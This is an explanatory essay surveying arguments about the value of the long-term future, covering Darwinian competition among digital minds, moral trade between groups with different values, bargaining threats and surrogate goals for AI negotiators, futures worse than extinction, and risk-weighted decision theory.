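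Digital minds could change much faster, because they could copy themselves and alter the copies. Competition might select for minds that concentrate better and enjoy work more, or for minds that are more afraid of doing badly. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds would lose conscious experience altogether because it didn't help them in the economy. The economist Robin Hanson has described a similar process in space, where settlers who use resources only to reproduce and claim more territory gradually replace those who use them for anything else.

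Present conditions may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the pollution from fossil fuels is costly. If competition decided everything, such policies shouldn't last. Assadi thinks they do because technology has been changing too fast for the most competitive practices at any one stage to take over. If technology eventually stops advancing, the most competitive practices will have time to take over.

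#### Agreeing not to compete

A civilisation that understood the danger might prevent it, because many races leave all the competitors worse off. If two groups rush to claim galaxies and burn much of their gains as fuel, both would be better off going more slowly, so both have a reason to agree to slow down. *For A Deep Reflection* gives this as one reason for careful planning with the help of superintelligent AI. It expects such planning to prevent most value from being lost to Darwinian pressures.

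People sometimes manage such agreements without a government to enforce them. Assadi gives the example of Alanya, Turkey, where fishers were at risk of overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, and the fishers monitored one another.

Compromise is harder when the stakes are higher and the parties can't trust one another. Suppose two countries both believe that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand more. Future rivals might jointly build machines to enforce their agreements, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. In 2015 an annual programming contest asked entrants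 to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that appeared to work properly but could be made to give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

Other groups may be unable to reach an agreement with one that wants expansion for its own sake, because it doesn't regard a wasteful race as a loss. They can copy most of its methods, but they have to save some resources for what they value, which may slow them down slightly.

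Even a slight disadvantage matters if competition goes on long enough, so the danger depends heavily on whether the competition ever stops. Suppose two groups start with half the population each and spread at rates of 1 and 1.01. Under the replicator equation, the slower group's share falls to about 27% after 100 steps and to less than 1% after 500. But if the groups reach the limits of the available territory after 100 steps and can defend what they hold, the slower group keeps its 27%.

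Assadi lists three conditions that could each stop it: a world government, strong coordination without one, or a strong advantage for defenders. Isolated islanders such as the Andamanese once had such an advantage, since farming peoples had no ships that could reach them. The expansion of the universe may eventually give distant groups of galaxies a similar kind of protection. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of the three conditions, and humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI first, its probability is at least

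P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each of these three probabilities at one-half must put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. If the three are equal, each must be below about 22% for their product to fall below 1%. Assadi proposes no probabilities of his own. The formula mainly shows that anyone who dismisses the danger must be fairly confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

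Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* quotes Bostrom's view that it is "more likely true than not" that Earth-based life will eventually form a singleton, a single agency that makes decisions at the highest level. But a world government could become a worldwide tyranny, and Assadi warns that trying to create one might make things worse. He suggests that promoting coordination between states may be more promising.

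Assadi also doesn't claim that an evolutionary future would be bad. Competition produced much of the present world, including many good things, and useful traits such as curiosity and cooperation may be valuable in themselves. If consciousness comes with any mind that can understand itself and plan ahead, competition won't remove it. The threat to cosmic optimism is that usefulness differs from goodness, so a process that selects only for usefulness would produce something close to the best possible future only by great luck.

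### Good outcomes that nobody aims at

A good future may not require luck if something leads people to do what is good. Adam Smith observed that we get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because they look after their own interests. Hardly anyone in history has worked to make the whole world rich, yet it is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, because people can all gain from trade and cooperation. Perhaps people pursuing their own interests would make the future excellent in the same way.

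Forethought thinks self-interest could lead to a good future if the total amount of wellbeing is what matters and people recognise the value of good experiences by having them. Otherwise, it expects self-interest to fall well short. Self-interest gives people little reason to create good lives for others, and it may lead them to create bad ones, for example by making digital servants. If some things, such as the beauty of nature, are valuable without being good for anyone, self-interest won't protect them either. People may not even pursue their own good. For example, even if pleasure is all that makes a life go well, many would refuse to become machines for producing it.

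Christiano similarly sees no law of nature that makes productive beings happy. He thinks a future population might consist mostly of automation that experiences nothing, or of minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Self-interest wouldn't lead such minds to change themselves to be happier.

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* claims that people are generally lazy, not evil, so they cause suffering only when it saves them effort. The most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering, and avoiding it will take less effort as technology improves. Technology should therefore lead to a future with less suffering.

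Factory farming shows both the appeal of this argument and its weakness. People want cheap meat, not miserable animals, and might switch to meat grown without animals if it were cheaper. But for decades the cheapest method has involved enormous suffering, so efficiency and kindness can conflict for a long time. They might conflict again if fear made digital workers more productive than joy did. Even if the argument is correct, it gives a reason to expect little suffering but no reason to expect much of what makes a future good, because even a universe of unfeeling machines would be free of suffering.

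Some valuable things are useful for almost any purpose. Whatever people in the future want, they will probably acquire knowledge, build impressive things, spread life and satisfy many of their own preferences. If any of these is good in itself, the future will contain a lot of it, but Forethought thinks people will still produce much less than they could. Suppose Alice wants to own as many books as possible, and Bob wants books only because he finds it useful to be well read. Bob will buy quite a few, but Alice will end up with far more, including many she never opens. If owning books were what made a future good, a world of people like Bob would contain plenty of value but miss most of what was possible.

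How much value by-products add therefore depends on how much better deliberate efforts are. Christiano, who holds a roughly linear view, suspects that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. On a linear view, 1% of the resources can produce at most 1% of the best feasible value. If the altruists' contribution is more than half of the total, everyone else adds less than another 1%, and the whole future is worth under 2% of the best. Christiano expects altruists to control far more than 1%. But if he is right about how much better they use resources, a future that relied on self-interest to produce good outcomes would lose nearly all of the best feasible value.

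## Estimating what trade between groups with different values would add

A minority with correct values might bargain with everyone else and so achieve far more than its share of resources would suggest. Forethought considers this the most likely way of reaching a mostly-great future, if few futures are mostly great. This route requires partial convergence, in which only some people come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse set the minimum at one person in a million, or about 8,000 people in today's population.

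### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat because it is convenient. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more.

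People with opposing goals can still gain from trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a campaign for it. If the donations would cancel out, both do better by giving the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The trade can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If Rebecca thinks her campaign is twice as effective as his, she regards the two political donations together as worth $500 to her side. She should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

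A trade of this kind makes the world better in the view of the people who agree to it, but they may all be wrong. Ord thinks moral trade would probably still help, because people's moral views are likely to cluster near the correct one even if nobody holds it. This argument is weaker if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, the correct view would seem alien to most people. Their route to a great future therefore needs somebody with the correct view to take part in the bargaining.

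In Forethought's main example, most people hold common-sense views on which a Common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a Common-sense utopia, and the minority fills the other galaxies with whatever it thinks best. The minority gives up only one galaxy in about 20 billion. Without trade, a minority with 1% of the resources could have achieved only about 1% of the value possible on its view.

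In that case, the majority starts with 99% of the galaxies and trades nearly all of them away. It might accept very little in return, such as the minority's share of the Milky Way, because it has almost no use for the galaxies it gives up. It would ask for more if other groups also wanted distant galaxies, or if it found the utilitarians' plans for them repugnant.

### Compatible and incompatible values

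People gain the most from trade when they want different things. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Forethought expects several such differences to last even in a very advanced society. Some groups may want rocky planets to live on, others may want to preserve beautiful regions of space, and some may care especially about our solar system. Impatient people can sell claims on the distant future to patient ones, and cautious people can sell claims on galaxies that aliens may already have settled.

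Two groups can also gain by using the same resources to serve both their values. Suppose one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. Working separately, each achieves half of what it could have achieved with everything. If they instead pool their resources to create a society of blissful and wise people, and each group considers it 90% as good as a society designed for its values alone, each achieves 90% of what it could have achieved with everything.

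This method has a low limit when both views are linear. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two equally powerful groups can at most double what each achieves, even if their joint project is almost perfect for both. A hundredfold gain would require a project that was nearly ideal on a hundred views, and such a project probably doesn't exist. If each group wants matter in its own exact arrangement, even two groups may find no joint project worthwhile. A compromise that is 30% as good as the ideal on each view is worse for both than splitting the resources in half.

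Groups with similar values can gain less from trading with each other than with groups whose values differ more. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Claudia mostly cares about the environment, so Annie and Bob could each probably gain more by trading with her than with each other.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described a person who can be optimistic because she and everyone else can provide what the other values while giving up little. He thought this position might be harder to defend than it first appears but was "not totally doomed". It suits someone who wants a few star systems arranged in a particular way much better than someone who wants all of them arranged that way.

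### How much the correct view would control

If the correct view is linear, its supporters can buy resources from people who are easily satisfied, but they must compete with everyone else whose wants never run out. The result then depends heavily on what share of resources the supporters of each linear view start with.

Very few people today care what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. That suggests altruists would begin with a large share of the resources controlled by people with linear preferences. But AI-aided reflection and great wealth might lead many more people, including selfish ones, to act on such preferences.

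MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if 1 in N people are altruistic when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. For N = 1,000, altruists are 0.1% of the population and 1% of those with linear preferences. Suppose that the altruists all hold the correct view, that everyone starts equally rich, and that people with linear preferences buy nearly everything from the others but can't gain by trading among themselves. Trade then raises the value of the future tenfold, from the 0.001 the altruists would have achieved alone to about 0.01, a hundredth of the value of the best future.

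On the same assumptions, a mostly-great future requires N to be 20 or less, so at least 5% of people must be altruists with the correct view. The factor of ten also depends on a guess about everyone else's preferences. If all altruists have linear preferences, that factor implies that about one person in ten has linear preferences of some kind. If reflection or wealth gave everybody linear preferences, the altruists' advantage would disappear.

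### Goods that everyone values a little

The calculation treats each person as wanting one thing. Forethought argues in its 2026 essay that trade could achieve much more if people who mainly want different things also share a weaker preference. It uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming.

Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each person can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. She values a galaxy of simulations of herself at 1,000 and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, whoever owns it, at 1. If everyone acts alone, they all choose simulations and get 1,000 each. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations, they each get 1,000,000.

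A thousandfold gain is far more than two linear views could get from a joint project, and it doesn't require anyone to be very altruistic. But it does require many participants. If only 500 people owned all the galaxies, each would have to give up 1,000 to gain 500, so no one would make the deal. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely. It considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million between private and shared wants quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

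The agreement is hard to enforce because each person would do slightly better by breaking it. Someone who kept her simulations while everyone else cooperated would get 1,000,999. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If the contract needs only 90% of people to sign, each person may hope that others will contribute instead. People might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought concludes that taxation is the most promising solution, which is a reason to combine widely shared power with a government that can collect taxes.

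Another possibility is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that your choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. If you fund the shared good, you can expect many of them to do so too. Cheating would be pointless because it would be evidence that the others were cheating. Even a world dictator would therefore have a reason to cooperate. This works only for people who accept a disputed theory of decision-making and believe that enough distant minds resemble their own.

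The gains also depend on the form of people's preferences. Someone who always gives away 6% of her income, whatever the price of doing good, won't give more when an agreement multiplies the effect of each dollar. If private wants have diminishing returns, dividing wealth among many people who can't coordinate may reduce spending on shared goods, because each of them has private wants to satisfy first.

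People may also share the wrong preference. They might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves. A nationalist who values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. Forethought sees some hope if there are moral truths, since many people might then place at least a little value on the best use of resources. People might still prefer societies of happy humans to other minds that could flourish more with the same resources.

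### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to threaten one another. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Ord describes a milder version, in which a man who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord isn't worried that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if they thought it did more harm than good. Threats are harder to escape, since Alice can make one even if Bob has announced that he never pays.

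A few executed threats can do enormous damage if bads weigh more than goods. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, such threats use 1% of all resources and the other 99% goes to the best possible use. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. The future can also be worse than extinction under equal weighting if some bads take far fewer resources to produce than any goods that would make up for them.

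Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with the correct view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources by giving in to those who do. Laws against blackmail and duress offer some protection today, but they still permit some threats that would destroy value. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, though they say they have not studied the subject deeply. There is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

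One proposed defence is to give an AI negotiator a surrogate goal, an extra goal that diverts threats towards something harmless. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses to give in and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

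In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow this policy. In 101 scenarios, they compared a model's response to an ordinary threat with its response to an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply telling the model to treat the two alike worked poorly. Further training worked much better. So did a three-step method in which the model detected the money-burning threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and responded to the translation without seeing the original. This method interfered least with the model's other behaviour.

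This is evidence that AI agents can adopt a surrogate goal, but Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent has done so. Her threats also remain as effective as before, so she can still extort resources. Surrogate goals could therefore prevent much of the suffering that threats might cause, but they would not protect the resources of people with correct values.

### How the result depends on the correct view

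Forethought estimates the chances of a mostly-great future on different moral views, assuming partial convergence and trade. The estimates in the middle column of the table assume that carrying out threats uses up a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Correct moral view | With threats | Without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with goods and bads counted jointly and bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
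| Bounded, with goods and bads counted jointly and bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with goods and bads counted separately and similar limits on both | Unlikely; value at most about zero | Likely |
| Bounded above, with goods and bads counted separately and no limit, or a much larger one, on bads | Unlikely; probably worse than extinction | Likely |
| Linear, with bads not much weightier | Uncertain; unlikely unless other groups' values are unusually compatible | Unlikely unless values are unusually compatible |
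| Linear, with bads much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely unless values are unusually compatible |

The two "likely" results for separate counting seem too optimistic, since one bad star system among 10^22 is enough to keep a future from being mostly great on those views. Even if threats were prevented, people could still create that much suffering through cruelty, carelessness or self-interest.

Since nobody knows which view is correct, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if doing so requires some sacrifice. They also recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easily satisfied, because that share could be enough to secure a near-best future on many of those views. How much this matters depends on how one compares the stakes on bounded and linear views.

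### Whether people would make the trades

Moral trade is rare today. One example is the debt-for-nature swap. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia agreed to protect parts of the Amazon. More than 140 such swaps have followed. Repledge, a website created before the 2012 American presidential election, would have let Democratic and Republican donors redirect matching contributions to charity, but it shut down before anyone made a trade.

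*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election to find out whether people object to the idea itself. Large majorities were open to deals in which political opponents both redirect their donations to a neutral cause. A smaller majority approved of similar deals between opponents and defenders of abortion. People with stronger views were less willing to trade. Their main worry was that the other side would cheat, and many respondents also disliked treating moral beliefs as goods for sale. A later abstract of the work, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, adds that trading may itself make opponents more tolerant.

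The survey gives some reason to think that ordinary moral disagreement need not prevent trade. It gives less reason to think so for people with intense convictions, who may be the ones bargaining over distant galaxies. Polarisation also makes deals harder to find, because people who disagree about more issues have fewer neutral causes to support together.

Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that moral trade requires. If Paul agrees to become a vegetarian in a trade with Victoria, she has to trust that he isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts and to find good bargains with very little effort. Such contracts could prevent cheating, but they can't establish what Paul would have done without the deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that unbreakable commitments could be dangerous,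 because several AI systems might each commit to demands that are incompatible with the others'.

### Who bargains, and when

Concentrated power can stop trade from helping even if contracts work perfectly. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the correct view, and powerful people are no more or less likely than others to hold it. If ten people control the world, the chance that at least one of them holds it is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If 10,000 people share control, the chance is over 99.99%. Those who hold the correct view might have only a tiny share of the power, but they could still offer trades.

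Wide participation isn't enough if the majority can forbid what a minority values. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to laws against psychedelic drugs. Most people don't much want these drugs, but a minority value them highly, and they arguably do little harm to society. A future majority might similarly ban the activities that matter most on the correct view, while gaining little from the ban. Democratic voting can also go wrong if people vote mainly to show loyalty to their group.

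The timing of a bargain can also change its result. Many people now want comforts that they would soon have enough of, so others could provide them using few resources in exchange for a claim on distant galaxies. Once those people are rich, they will already have the comforts and may want more galaxies instead. People bargaining early also don't yet know what they would value after reflection, so they may be willing to commit to a fair process without knowing which side it will favour. But fewer of them may hold the correct view, because many will not have had time to reflect.

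## Allowing for futures worse than extinction

Most of the estimates so far fall between 0, the value of extinction, and 1, the value of the best feasible future. But a civilisation that filled many star systems with misery would be worse than no civilisation, so its value would be negative.

The gambles that define the scale also work below zero. Take a future X that is worse than extinction, and consider a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and X otherwise. At some p, the gamble is exactly as good as extinction, so p + (1 − p)v = 0, and the value of X is

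v = −p/(1 − p)

If a 50–50 gamble between the best future and X is as good as extinction, X is worth −1. If the chance of the best future must be 99% for the gamble to be as good as extinction, X is worth −99.

Suppose someone expects the future to be worth 0.1 on average, then realises she has ignored a 1% chance of a terrible future. If that future is worth −1, her estimate falls to (0.99 × 0.1) − 0.01 = 0.089. If it is worth −100, her estimate falls to about −0.9.

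The pessimistic view is therefore different from the view that survival is bad on balance. Someone who expects the future to be worth 0.05 thinks it will fall far short of the best but is still glad that humanity survives. The future can also be bad in expectation even if disaster is unlikely. In the example above, the estimate can be −0.9 even though the terrible future has only a 1% chance of happening.

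Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent hell is an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives, because it is a drastic loss of humanity's potential. Flourishing assumes that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, so it excludes such futures. But judging whether preventing extinction is good in expectation requires averaging over every future without extinction, including the hells. Someone could therefore put Flourishing at 0.5 and still think that survival is bad on balance.

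### Reasons to expect a bad future

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022), a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, complains that people who work to prevent extinction usually assume that human survival and expansion into space would be very good. He listed the arguments on both sides and scored the strength of each. When he combined his own scores or other people's by different methods, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how the total varied between methods, not how likely the future is to be bad, and Anthis advises strong scepticism about all such estimates.

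Several of Anthis's arguments concern beings that can suffer but can't protect themselves. Future minds may be small, strange and under their creators' control, with nothing to offer in a bargain. He mentions that people might use them for labour, experiments, war games, revenge or threats.

Suffering may also be easier to produce than anything valuable. If a good life depends on many things and the failure of any one is enough to make it miserable, careless use of technology will tend to produce misery. Evolution may already have done so in wild animals, since natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, whether or not the animals enjoy their lives.

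The evidence is hard to weigh because the same fact can support both sides. Hardly anyone wants farm animals to suffer, which suggests that people mean well. But people could end factory farming and choose not to, so Anthis also lists it as a harm that people arguably intend.

On some moral views, a future can be bad on balance even if happiness far exceeds suffering. The mildest give suffering extra weight. A future with 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering is bad on balance if suffering gets more than 100 times the weight of happiness. On stronger views, which philosophers call lexical, no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently extreme suffering. A vast civilisation would very probably contain some suffering of that kind, even if most of its members lived well.

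People who hold these views often point to an implication of the total view called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It says that any world of blissful people who never suffer is worse than some world where even more people live in torment, but enough others have lives barely worth living. Critics of suffering-focused views answer that people can't grasp enormous quantities of happiness and so undervalue them. Defenders of these views reply that evolution has biased us in the other direction, because creatures that didn't find life worth its pains would have left fewer descendants.

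Even someone who cares only about suffering need not prefer human extinction. Wild animals would go on suffering after humans died out, whereas surviving humans might one day help them. Another civilisation might also settle the same part of space and behave worse than humans would have.

### Reasons to expect a good one

If few people want bad outcomes for their own sake, deliberate efforts will mostly make the future better. *Beyond Existential Risk* expects some future actors to try to maximise the good and a much smaller but nonzero number to try to maximise the bad. Suppose the first group controls 1% of all resources, the second controls 0.01%, and the rest go to things of no value. On a linear view that weighs good and bad equally, the future is worth 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. That is far worse than the best feasible future but clearly better than extinction. If suffering counts a thousand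 times as much, the future is worth 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, which is worse than extinction.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that our descendants will probably have values close to those that people today would hold after careful thought, and the technology to act on them. They think this makes survival good in expectation on most views on which welfare matters. They add that efforts to prevent extinction tend to reduce other catastrophes and encourage global cooperation.

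This argument requires less moral agreement than cosmic optimism does. For the future to be better than nothing, people only have to prefer happy lives to miserable ones and act on that preference when doing so requires little sacrifice, even if they never find the best use of a galaxy.

Critics reply that a great deal of suffering has happened without anyone wanting it. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the harm that humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand enormously. Anthis also thinks that the essay covers only a small part of the evidence. A defender can answer that accidental suffering will usually be much less concentrated than happiness produced on purpose. This answer is much weaker if nobody pursues happiness on a large scale or if suffering gets special weight.

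*Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (Rozendal, 2019) gives a reason to reduce extinction risk even if the future would be worse than extinction. Wars, pandemics and other things that could kill everyone could also cause catastrophes that leave survivors, and Rozendal expects these catastrophes to make the long-term future worse. Work that reduces both risks might therefore be good on balance.

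### Not knowing whether the future is good or bad

Perhaps the arguments on both sides are worth very little, because nobody can say anything useful about a time so far away. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint by Kruus, distinguishes two versions of this idea. On the strong version, we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad. On the weak version, we know so little that we should account for our ignorance when we calculate expected values.

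Kruus's evidence comes mostly from the record of forecasting. Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic forecasts for 20 years, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. Population and climate projections rarely extend beyond about a century. Yet well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Kruus also cites Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who knew a future discovery would already have made it, and that nobody can therefore predict history if knowledge drives it.

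Kruus argues that if the strong version is true, a rational person should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. The expected value of the long-term future then falls from 10^28 or more to zero. Preventing extinction would be worth roughly the lives it saved at the time, and some global health charities would do more good for the same money.

However, the strong version needs an almost perfect balance between good and bad futures. Suppose that good futures have a 50.5% probability and bad ones of the same size 49.5%. The expected value is then 1% of 10^28, or 10^26, which is still enormous. Even a weak reason to think good futures are more likely is enough to upset the balance, and we seem to have one, since few people want suffering for its own sake. This reason doesn't depend on predicting particular events. We can be fairly sure that the French will prefer pleasure to agony in 2100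 without knowing who will govern them.

Faint reasons for expecting a bad future affect the estimate just as much as faint reasons for expecting a good one. So although the weak version is much easier to believe, it leaves the sign of the estimate very sensitive to small changes in judgement.

### A low ceiling and no floor

The views that make a near-best future easiest to reach put a low limit on how good a future can be, which raises the question of whether they should also limit how bad one can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose that this will happen unless someone builds a machine that has probability p of painlessly ending civilisation first, and otherwise makes the hell ten times as large.

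If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, building the machine is better only if 10 × (1 − p) < 1, so p must be above 0.9. (The paper mistakenly gives the condition as p below 0.1.) Many people will find this reasonable, although they don't think that a paradise ten times as large is close to ten times as good. Enlarging a hell enough would apparently double its badness, however bad it already is.

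A floor would also have strange consequences. Forethought points out that if a world were already close to the floor, further suffering would hardly lower its value. Some views with a floor would then imply that we should add any amount of torment for the sake of a little happiness.

But without a floor, a low ceiling makes survival look very dangerous. Let the ceiling be 1, and suppose that Common-sense utopia around a single star is already close to it. Let a hell around a single star be worth −1. A hell that filled all 10^22 reachable star systems would then be worth −10^22. If it has probability q and every other future reaches the ceiling, the expected value of survival is

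(1 − q) − (q × 10^22)

This is negative if q is more than about one in 10^22, which is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 73 times in a row.

Even a hell around only a million stars would make survival bad in expectation if its probability were more than about one in a million. Such small risks matter much less on a linear view that weighs happiness and suffering equally, because a good future can be as large as a bad one.

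A low ceiling on value supports optimism because it makes near-best futures common. But if a view with such a ceiling sets no floor on how bad a future can be, it may also imply that extinction would be better than risking a very bad future. Forethought calls this conclusion strange and treats it as a reason to doubt such views. The conclusion might not follow if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence, since MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the aliens might be even more likely to create a hell.

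One could also ignore tiny probabilities. But then there is less need for a ceiling, since part of the reason for adopting one was to stop tiny chances of vast paradises from dominating every decision.

### Risk aversion and extinction

All these calculations weight each outcome by its probability. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers what happens if we may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022), he begins with four possible futures, in which one unit of value is a year of extraordinary pleasure for one person:

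| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy, with ten billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable, with as many people as the first | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one. Pettigrew compares a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 with one that peacefully and painlessly raises it by the same amount. Both change the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. Compared with doing nothing, the first charity raises expected value by about a billion units, and the second lowers it by about as much.

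Pettigrew then applies risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. For a gamble that gives a good outcome g with probability p and a bad outcome b otherwise, it replaces p with a function R(p):

value = b + R(p) × (g − b)

If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value, and if R(p) = p^1.5, the person is cautious. Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. If her R(p) = p^1.5, the gamble is worth only about 35 species to her, so she chooses the certain 49.

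The same degree of caution reverses the ranking of the charities. The long happy future is now weighted as if its chance were about 1 in 32 million, and the long miserable one as if its chance were about 1 in 7 million. The charity that hastens extinction therefore ranks first, doing nothing second, and the charity that prevents extinction last. Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this ranking. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value or with judging acts by their consequences, but he remains agnostic.

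The result depends heavily on an unknown probability. If the chance of the long miserable future were 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million, preventing extinction would be the better choice under the same formula and degree of caution. Pettigrew also assumes that great pain can be as bad as great pleasure is good. One could also question the treatment of Sheila. If she prefers 49 species for certain, perhaps 100 species are not worth more than twice as much to her as 49, and we need no separate theory of risk to explain her choice.

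#### Other people's attitudes to risk

Pettigrew also argues that even people who aren't cautious themselves should be cautious on behalf of others. He imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would want to go on and three to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that the preferences of more cautious people deserve extra weight when a decision could seriously harm them.

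Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the example differently. The leader may have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a doctor is allowed to perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

They add that our choices affect who will exist, and so whose attitudes to risk we have to respect. Suppose a woman could have a child now, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. If she waited, she would have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The first child's caution would favour her having waited, while the second child's love of risk would favour her having taken the gamble, so whichever choice she makes, she should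 have made the other.

*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* adds the related objection that nobody has found a way to combine the interests of different possible populations that also respects each person's attitude to risk. These objections weaken the argument that everybody must be cautious about the future, but they don't affect someone who is cautious on her own account.

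Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's last reply applies to her as well. If she fears a long miserable future, she can work against permanent tyranny, war and factory farming. However cautious one is, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a good one than to shift it to extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about a peaceful extinction, since everyone would have to stop having children. Violent attempts could make a miserable future more likely. So even if Pettigrew's calculation is correct, in practice it supports preventing the worst futures, not ending humanity.

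### Leaving the decision to successors

A common response to this uncertainty is that humanity should survive for now and decide later. Extinction is almost certainly irreversible, whereas survivors can learn more and change course. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity continues to exist, it always has "the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future". Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open.

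*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from Rozendal's thesis, argues that the option's value depends on who would make the later choice. To rescue a future that was going badly, people would need both the ability to change it and the motivation to do so for everyone's good. Keeping the option open achieves nothing if they lack either. If they have both, the future is unlikely to be bad in the first place, because wise, powerful and well-coordinated people would already have improved it.

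Suppose there is an even chance that our successors have both the ability and the motivation to change course. If they do, the future would be heading for disaster only 1% of the time, and they would always prevent it. If they don't, disaster happens 20% of the time. Without the option to change course, the total probability of disaster would be 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 10.5%. The option lowers it to 10%, a reduction of less than a twentieth.

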